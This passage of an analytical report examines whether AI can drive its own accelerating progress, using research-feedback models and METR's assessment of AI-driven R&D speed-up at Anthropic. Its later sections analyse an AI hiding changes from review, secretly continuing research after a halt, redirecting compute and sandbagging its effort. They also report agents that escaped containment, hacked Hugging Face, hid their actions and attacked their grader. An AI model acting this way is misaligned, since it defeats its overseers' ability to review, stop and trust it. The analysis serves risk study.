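Tadepalli then ran the model many times, each time drawing the uncertain numbers at random from their likely ranges. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the runs. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the runs, and the speed of efficiency progress mattered more than all the other uncertain numbers combined. In the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, none kept accelerating, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or for training new models,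 so 49% is not the chance of an intelligence explosion.

### Waiting for experiments

AIs that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as to think. Suppose a company has enough compute for 100 large experiments a year, and ten of them lead to an improvement. A million AI researchers could choose better experiments, but even if all 100 succeeded, progress would be only ten times as fast, unless the researchers found bigger improvements or learned to test ideas with less compute.

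Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, which measures how easily a company can use more of one to make up for less of the other. If it is above 1, adding AI labor can keep raising research output on a fixed set of chips, but if it is below 1, the chips limit how far output can rise. In that case, an intelligence explosion would require ideas to get easier to find so quickly that a fixed team of human researchers could set one off, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

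They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. When compute gets cheaper compared with researchers' wages, a company that can easily replace one with the other should buy much more compute for each researcher. Whitfill and Wu tested this in two ways and got opposite answers:

- When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, so labor could replace compute easily.
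- When they counted experiments close to the size of the largest models, it was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without more experiments.

The answers differ because the price of compute fell while the largest models grew. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but the largest model needs 100 times as much, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Companies bought far more compute as its price fell, which suggests that they could easily replace labor with it. But large experiments became more expensive and companies kept paying for them, which suggests that these experiments were essential.

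We cannot tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third as large as training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments that year as for final training runs. It would not matter if the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year. But Whitfill and Wu warn that if the true ratio changed a lot over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong.

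Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum also objected that better algorithms let experiments use less compute, so compute had effectively become cheaper by more than the first estimate assumed. Whitfill agreed that this made the first estimate wrong. The second is unaffected because better algorithms also go into the largest models, and the two effects cancel out. Whitfill also accepted that if software improvements speed up both the AI's thinking and its experiments enough for each to accelerate, an explosion can happen even if one cannot replace the other.

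Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that labor can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than in the industries economists have usually studied. AI researchers whom Forethought interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* still expected experiments to be a bottleneck. But they thought AI could get much more out of each experiment by designing it better, running it at a smaller scale, or working on improvements that don't need large training runs, such as changes to the harness around a model. Overall, they thought progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast.

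Ho and Whitfill work out an intermediate case in which adding labor always helps, but by less and less. With compute fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research output by only about 26%. If r is 0.95, each doubling of efficiency then takes about 1.6 times as long as the last. Progress would accelerate only if r were above 3, which is higher than any of the estimates above for AI software.

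Progress could still be very fast for a while. If automation made research ten times as fast and the effect lasted only a year, AI would make ten years' progress in that year.

### Measuring the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback into links and ask how strong each one is. A link's strength is its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. With this approach, they don't have to decide exactly how people, AI and compute combine.

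The main loop has two links. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI finds better algorithms faster. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities of its links. For example, if 1% better algorithms made AI 2% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability made algorithmic progress 0.3% faster, the loop's strength would be 0.6. They then add the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, which is usually negative because ideas get harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating if the total is above 1.

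A rough estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling the efficiency of training raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to research at about 1, so those 4.5 points would have to double research productivity for progress to sustain its own acceleration. That is a productivity gain of about 15% per point.

The actual figure seems to have been lower. Anthropic's best models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, the company's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive by the end of that period. If that is right, and AI had no effect on their productivity at the start, the gain was about 9% per point. At that rate, 4.5 points would make research only about 1.5 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

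They also think the gain per point is rising. The improvements from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than those from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points could therefore hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points was worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, each was worth about 9%, which is below it.

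Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the estimate "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate also assumes that better algorithms and more training compute are interchangeable. If most future discoveries help mainly large models, as the transformer did, AI could find many better algorithms but gain little from them until it had more training compute.

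Acceleration could also be limited to certain skills. The loop requires AI to be good at AI research, but not at nursing or running a hotel. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, especially where a computer can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics. The economy might then grow at its usual pace while AI research sped up dramatically.

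Even progress in algorithms might come in spurts. If AI could improve only one of the processes used in training, progress would eventually stall until the others improved.

### A reproduction number for improvements

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where it is the average number of people each infected person infects. If one of two identical AI companies happens to find an extra improvement, its lead grows from one development cycle to the next when the reproduction number for improvements is above 1, and shrinks when it is below 1.

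To calculate the reproduction number, Burtsev multiplies the possible gain in research productivity by the share that survives testing and reaches the next system, then divides by how much harder further progress has become. Suppose an improvement could make research 3% more productive, but half of that gain is lost because people are slow to check the AI's work. If further progress has become 1% harder, the reproduction number is 1.5. If even slower checking lost three-quarters of the gain, the number would fall to 0.75, and the acceleration could end even though the AI was no less capable.

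Burtsev's threshold closely resembles that of Cunningham and colleagues, but his model also includes the delay before an improvement helps with further research. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the lead can grow by at most half every six months, however much research the company does. Cutting the delay to three months would let it grow by up to half every three months.

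Burtsev concludes that fast progress does not show that AI is driving its own acceleration. A company that hired more people and bought more chips could make rapid progress with a reproduction number below 1. Another company could have a number slightly above 1 and show no obvious acceleration for some time.

Companies can also accelerate together when none of them could do so alone. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's, through published research or shared tools. Each then has a combined number of 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. If they stopped sharing ideas, each would fall back to 0.7.

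### Software, chip technology and chip production

So far, the supply of chips has stayed fixed. AI could also improve chip technology, so that each chip does more work, or chip production, so that factories make more of them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers both software and hardware but concentrates on an explosion through software alone, which it finds possible on preliminary evidence. Software is also much the fastest loop at present:

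| Loop | What has to happen each time | Rough time at present |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Find, test and adopt a better algorithm or train a new model | Days for a new harness, months for a new model |
| Chip technology | Design a better chip, manufacture it and install it | Two to three years |
| Chip production | Build factories and the machines that equip them | Three years or more |

AI might shorten all of these. If Binder is right about how fast a fully automated economy could grow, chip production could eventually speed up a lot.

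The slower loops could keep the fast one going. Suppose r is 0.8, so that software progress would gradually slow down on a fixed set of chips. Suppose also that the number of chips keeps doubling and AI researchers can make full use of them. Software efficiency could then eventually double four times for every doubling of chips. One doubling of chips and four of software efficiency make five doublings of research effort, which at an r of 0.8 yield four doublings of software efficiency, so the pattern could continue. If the number of chips doubled every two years, software efficiency would double every six months.

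This would not count as self-sustaining if people kept supplying the extra chips for their own reasons, but it might if AI earned the money to buy them. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek published a general model of such connected loops in April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues use it to add an economic feedback loop to their own model, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI.

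Feedback loops that are each too weak to keep progress accelerating can be strong enough together. Cunningham and colleagues set out a version of this. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.6, the loop in which revenue pays for training compute and data has a strength of 0.3, and the loop in which revenue pays for research compute has a strength of 0.2. The total is 1.1, so progress can keep accelerating.

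The total does not show how soon this would happen. The software loop could bring several years' progress in a few months and then stall for lack of chips. Progress might not speed up again until new factories opened a few years later.

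## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

By October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as a year or two earlier, and AI was probably a major reason. The most detailed public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed eleven weeks of work at the company.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

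According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. Between August 12 and October 29, the team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyze data. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team saw scores for unreleased models but never asked to try those models.

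METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Analysis | Recent growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
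| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old rate, one year brings almost as much progress as two years did before. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The wider range is therefore a better guide to how much we can learn from the benchmarks.

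METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the recent growth look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Including the newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. These models also weaken the argument that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could make that argument. However, Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

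Most of the team concluded from the benchmarks and other evidence that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the model has succeeded. Progress on open-ended work could be slower.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

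METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right and Anthropic's pace has doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as it used to.

METR reached this figure partly by considering other possible causes. It was confident that training compute had not grown fast enough to explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of it by October 2026.

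The interviews gave some support to both kinds of explanation. One researcher said people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, but with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and readers cannot check how METR weighed the evidence because Anthropic redacted much of it.

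METR's point about training compute also leaves out the compute that companies use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

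(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI has the same effect as doubling a company's research labor, and the company also doubles its research compute. Software progress would then be twice as fast. Without the extra compute, it would be only 1.46 times as fast, so AI alone would account for less than half of the increase. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is also below half.

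How convincing this is depends on how much research compute Anthropic added and on what we count as AI's effect. If the company bought more compute only because AI had given its researchers more experiments to run, AI was indirectly a cause of the whole increase. But in that case, a law limiting research compute could slow progress a lot without making the AI any less capable.

New methods can also speed up progress, even if AI does none of the research. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models. Reasoning models probably explain little of METR's result, though, because the first ones appeared in September 2024, well inside the earlier period that METR used for comparison.

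*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, though a less obvious one may still exist. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

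### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. This included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment more than they should.

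METR disclosed other reasons for caution. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. And METR noted that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions.

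In August, according to Brinsa, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. A fuller, private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under 2 times the earlier pace. It added that the true figure might plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

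### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's own best-known figure is much larger than 2. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from a few percent before February 2025.

Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. The extra output also includes work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work, but the fixes, though useful, did not bring the next model four years closer.

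Even if every line were as valuable as before, writing code is only part of research, which also involves choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to other researchers. Still, in a July 2026 post listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that the eightfold increase probably means AI has more than doubled what each researcher gets done.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps them only with that half. In the simplest version of his model, research output is the square root of the product of code and other work. With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

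The result hardly changes if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other. Here is what Kwa's model implies for three values of the elasticity of substitution, assuming that researchers divide their time as productively as possible:

| Elasticity | Speed of coding | Time spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to substitute) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
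| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 (easy to substitute) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers soon have enough of it and spend their time elsewhere. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would also free many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to explain the extra code. The two effects nearly cancel because 8 is close to e² (about 7.4), where small changes in the elasticity of substitution make almost no difference to the overall research speed-up.

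The model's result depends more on its other assumptions. If researchers had spent only 30% of their time coding before AI, the simplest version would give a 1.9-fold increase in research output instead of 2.8-fold. AI may also use more lines of code to do the same job. In a small METR trial from early 2025, developers who could use AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task, with a central estimate of 1.8. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.8 gives about 4.4, which lowers the estimated increase in research output to about 2.1-fold.

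Nate Rush, one of Kwa's colleagues, suggested that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines of code as necessary and that about half of that code might have very little value. That would leave less than three times as much useful code as before, and research output would rise only about 1.6-fold. People may also spend more time coding than is useful because AI has made it more fun. Much of a company's new code also goes into products, which can earn money without improving the next model.

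Kwa answers that wordier code is unlikely to explain most of the increase. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times its old level, and code per person then more than tripled. His central estimate is that coding agents make researchers about 2.5 times as productive. That estimate seems reasonable, but Rush's objections are strong enough that the figure could easily be below 2.

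In the model that Tadepalli uses, a 2.5-fold gain for researchers would make software progress only about 1.7 times as fast if compute stayed the same, because researchers also need compute for their experiments. Doubling the speed of software progress would take a 3.5-fold gain.

### Asking the researchers

Anthropic's staff give higher estimates. In March 2026, the company asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce with no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

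Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a literal fourfold gain very unlikely. Such a gain would mean that AI helps as much as letting every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including time spent thinking and in meetings.

People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them roughly 20% slower. The trial used much weaker models than today's, but people may still find it hard to judge their own speed. METR (2026) criticized the sample size, wording and coarse questions of a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about overall risk.

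By October, employees were reporting in informal Slack polls, which they answered by clicking emojis, a 12-fold gain from the company's best internal model. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

### Giving people and models a fixed task

Experiments can measure the speedup without relying on people's impressions. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

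This is some of the best evidence that newer models speed up research work, although it covers only one task. It also compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people worked than they would have without AI.

Anthropic gives each of its new models a similar task without a human partner. The model must speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But this kind of research is unusually easy to automate, because the goal is fixed and a computer can check the result.

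Anthropic has also let Claude choose its own experiments. One project tested whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. However, their solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

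Choosing a good direction is harder to measure. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, and asked several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the answers. It preferred the model's suggestion to what the researcher had done 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. This suggests that newer models are getting better at this kind of decision, but not that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic only chose moments when the researchers had made poor choices.

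### Evidence beyond Anthropic

Nearly all of these figures come from one company. Mowshowitz considers METR's findings consistent with what OpenAI has said, but OpenAI's own statements are weaker evidence than an outside assessment. At Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which is a precise figure but a much smaller one.

The *Technical primer* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on November 30, 2026 covers AI companies more broadly. It says they increasingly use agents to write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, AI systems also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. This closely matches the situation at Anthropic, but it doesn't show how much faster the other companies have become.

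Public discoveries could provide a check that doesn't require access to any company. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for signs that language models had sped up the rate of public discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. This method measures results instead of effort, so extra lines of code would not count as progress. But it can't include what companies keep secret, such as their best new training methods. A rise in discoveries could also come from more people looking for them.

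### From a doubling to a forecast

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, researchers must have become much more than twice as productive (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to supply half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

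Finding better algorithms takes compute for experiments as well as labor. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so multiplying labor by nine triples the pace of algorithmic progress. She gets a labor multiplier of 4 to 9 after allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. She then raises her estimate to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and keeping up the pace takes more and more labor. She sees some support for this estimate in the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

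The squaring step makes Cotra's estimate very sensitive to research compute. If Anthropic had also doubled its compute for experiments beyond the old trend, the estimated increase in labor would fall from 9x to 4.5x. Tadepalli's objection therefore matters even more for her estimate than for METR's.

Cotra thinks the gains could compound, and says a simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. But one doubling in speed does not show that another will follow, and METR's assessment supports the first doubling much better than the later ones. If Anthropic keeps moving at twice its old pace, it will make six years' worth of progress in three years. If the pace also doubles each year, to four and then eight times the old one, it will make 14 years' worth in the same three years.

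Mowshowitz likewise says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended a trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. Todd thought research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. His forecast assumes that the remaining work, including choosing what to study, will be no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over.

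In 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, had already moved its forecasts to earlier dates. It forecasts several milestones separately, including an "automated coder", an AI that could do all the programming at a leading AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had a median date of late 2029 for this milestone before he moved it earlier. An automated coder might still need people to decide which experiments to run, so it could arrive well before fully automated research. Mowshowitz thinks METR's assessment implies that progress is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

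Other forecasters disagree about how soon people will become unnecessary to AI research:

- In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in May, Anthropic's Jack Clark gives at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to do it without human involvement by the end of 2028.
- In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the chance of full automation by the same date is a little below 30%, about double the author's earlier estimate.
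- Kwa's simple model from February 2026 predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

All three forecasts came before METR's assessment, which has led many people to expect faster progress. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026. Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how far automation could go, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI* attributes the disagreement to their different assumptions. Faster progress on well-specified tasks does not resolve this disagreement if the hardest part of research is deciding what to work on.

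### Whose reasons?

Anthropic is clearly automating AI research, but none of these measurements shows that Claude wants to improve itself. METR's estimate would be the same whether or not Claude had goals of its own. Even the agents in the supervision project, which designed every experiment themselves, were working on a problem people had given them.

The motives of AI systems will matter more as people hand over more AI research to them. AISI points out that this gives each generation of AI more influence over the next. An AI that writes code to a researcher's design has few chances to influence its successor's goals, but one that chose the training data, designed the tests and judged the results would have many more, even if it had not sought that role.

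## Would an AI's own wish to improve make takeoff faster?

AI systems that improve AI on their developers' instructions might also want to improve, because greater capability would help them achieve their own goals. AI companies already spend enormous sums on making AI better, so this wish would make progress faster than with equally capable systems that lack it only if it added something the companies weren't already providing.

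### A bigger share for research

It might add resources. Suppose that in the first world a company uses 60% of its resources for research and the rest to serve customers, while in the second world the AI gets the research share up to 90%. Research then has 1.5 times as much to work with, so each doubling of software efficiency takes two-thirds as long at best. But the returns to research, r, stay the same, and in the simplest model r alone decides whether each doubling takes less time than the last. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months in the first world and 8 in the second:

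| r | Third doubling with 60% | Third doubling with 90% | Ten doublings with 60% | Ten doublings with 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 17.0 months | 11.3 months | 25 years | 16 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 8 months | 10 years | 6.7 years |
| 1.2 | 9.5 months | 6.3 months | 6.3 years | 4.2 years |

The AI's wish to improve saves time in every row. But progress still slows down when r is 0.8, and when r is 1.2 it would accelerate even without the wish.

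Each doubling would take two-thirds as long only in the best case, because extra effort often brings less than proportionate gains. If the speed of research rose with the square root of effort, each doubling would take 82% as long. The AI would also be taking resources from customers whose payments buy new chips, so it could later lose some of its gains. The amount it could move is limited too, since raising research's share of resources from 60% to 100% multiplies research effort by only 1.67.

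An AI's own wish to improve would matter more if developers cared less about improvement. At a company that put 10% of its resources into research, an AI that raised the share to 90% would multiply the research effort by nine. But the leading AI companies already give research a high priority. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) writes that the company could make its models better at mathematics research, but that recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research seem more urgent.

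Even a constant factor can matter in a race. Suppose r is 1 and two companies start equally efficient. If one doubles its efficiency every 12 months and the other every 8 months, then after four years the first is 16 times as efficient as when it started and the second is 64 times. The faster company's lead keeps growing, even though neither company's doubling time gets shorter.

### Getting around people

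The wish could do more than change a constant if it led to the end of human review. Suppose an AI needs 10 weeks to build its first successor, each new version takes half as long to build as the one before, and people take two weeks to review each version. Review takes up a sixth of the first 12-week cycle. By the sixth version, building takes about two days, and review takes up about 86% of the cycle. Ten versions take about 40 weeks, and no cycle can be shorter than two weeks. Without review, ten versions take about 20 weeks, and the cycles keep getting shorter until something else limits them.

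But developers have their own reasons to cut back on review. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and Claude now checks every proposed change for bugs. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that humans were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" in improving xAI's Grok models, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). If developers remove human review on their own, the AI's wish to improve doesn't make takeoff any faster. It does if developers want to keep reviewing changes and the AI avoids review, perhaps by hiding some of its changes.

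The two worlds would differ most if people wanted to stop altogether. Any further progress would come from the AI's own wish to improve, and the amount would depend on what resources the AI could get. Suppose developers stop for two years, r is 1, and an AI secretly carries on with 5% of the resources they used to put into research. It would make about five weeks' worth of normal progress in that time. If it got as many chips as the developers had been using, their decision to stop would not slow progress at all.

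AI agents have already gone well beyond what people asked them to do. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin writes that the agents broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their assigned tasks and hid what they were doing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that they also attacked targets unrelated to the task and tried to hack their grader.

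These agents seem to have wanted a better score rather than greater ability, but an AI that wanted to improve could use the same methods. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Most of those computers would be poor substitutes for thousands of AI chips at one site, at least for training a large model.

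An AI that helped decide how a company used its chips might not need to steal computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). But researchers found other uses for the chips, and an increase for other models made up for about 85% of the drop. People made that switch, but an AI in charge of the same chips could make a similar one for its own reasons, and it might be hard to tell the two apart.

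### How the wish could slow progress

An AI with its own goals might be a less useful researcher. It might refuse to build a successor that could have different goals, as Salib predicts, or only pretend to try. In the formula Tadepalli uses for Anthropic, halving research labor without changing compute cuts the speed of software progress to 68% of its original level. If AI systems did nearly all the research, secretly withholding half their effort would cancel the whole gain from raising the research share from 60% to 90%.

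An AI that wanted to improve itself only as a means to its final goal would also stop improving itself at some point to work on that goal, as in the earlier deadline model. A company with rivals has no such stopping point, because after each new AI system it will want another.

An AI caught trying to improve itself could end up even worse off. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Amodei cites the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting the whole industry to slow down. An AI that understood this would have reason to hide its efforts, or to hold back until people could no longer stop it.

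### Improvement without an agent that wants it

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler argued that AI could improve very quickly without any AI wanting to improve. In his model, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services, AI development is a collection of tasks that separate services could do, and none of them needs a goal beyond its current task. One service might propose new designs and another might train and test them. Developers then use the better designs to upgrade the services, which do the next round of work faster.

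Programmers already do something similar with compilers, the programs that turn code into instructions a computer can run. They often use one version of a compiler to build the next, and nobody thinks the compiler wants to get better. If Drexler is right, the first of the two worlds could have the whole feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. People could still build an agent with broad, long-term goals, but they wouldn't need one to automate AI research.

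The usual reply is that agents will outcompete more limited tools because they are more useful. The writer Gwern Branwen made this case in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An agent can act at once, without waiting for a person to carry out its advice. It can also learn faster by choosing which data to collect and which experiments to run. Companies that stick to limited tools may therefore lose to companies that use agents.

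AI companies have turned to agents, though they use them much as Drexler imagined using services. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every workday of human labor, but very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required someone to step in at least once. Anthropic says that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development, where "leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

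The attack on Hugging Face shows a weakness in Drexler's account. The agents involved also had assigned tasks, but they didn't stay within them. Giving an AI a limited job does not guarantee that it will use limited means, even if it has no wish to improve.

### One system or a whole economy

The effect of an AI's wish to improve also depends on whether a single system can pull ahead of everyone else. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in blog posts, which Yudkowsky's institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky thought that one AI could do this within weeks or even hours and end up far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many groups that used and improved one another's tools.

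Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools and keeps the best ones to itself until it can suddenly take over most industries. He thought the closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team gave a famous demonstration that included the first computer mouse shown in public, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

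Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. He asked why a small team of AIs should do any better.

Yudkowsky answered by pointing to what he called recursivity, or how quickly a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs. Engelbart's tools could help his team write software but could not give the team better brains, whereas an AI could produce a better AI. He also pointed out that an AI might take over all the poorly defended computing power on the internet and then keep other AIs from taking it, whereas several groups can use the same good design. Hanson was not persuaded that AIs would gain a lead more easily than human teams with good tools.

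The way people make progress in AI today looks more like Hanson's picture. Anthropic says that big new ideas arrive years apart and that most of the work is scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Several large companies with thousands of employees and many customers are doing this at once, and no system has left the others behind within weeks. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, though, because he was describing an AI that no longer needed people's help to improve.

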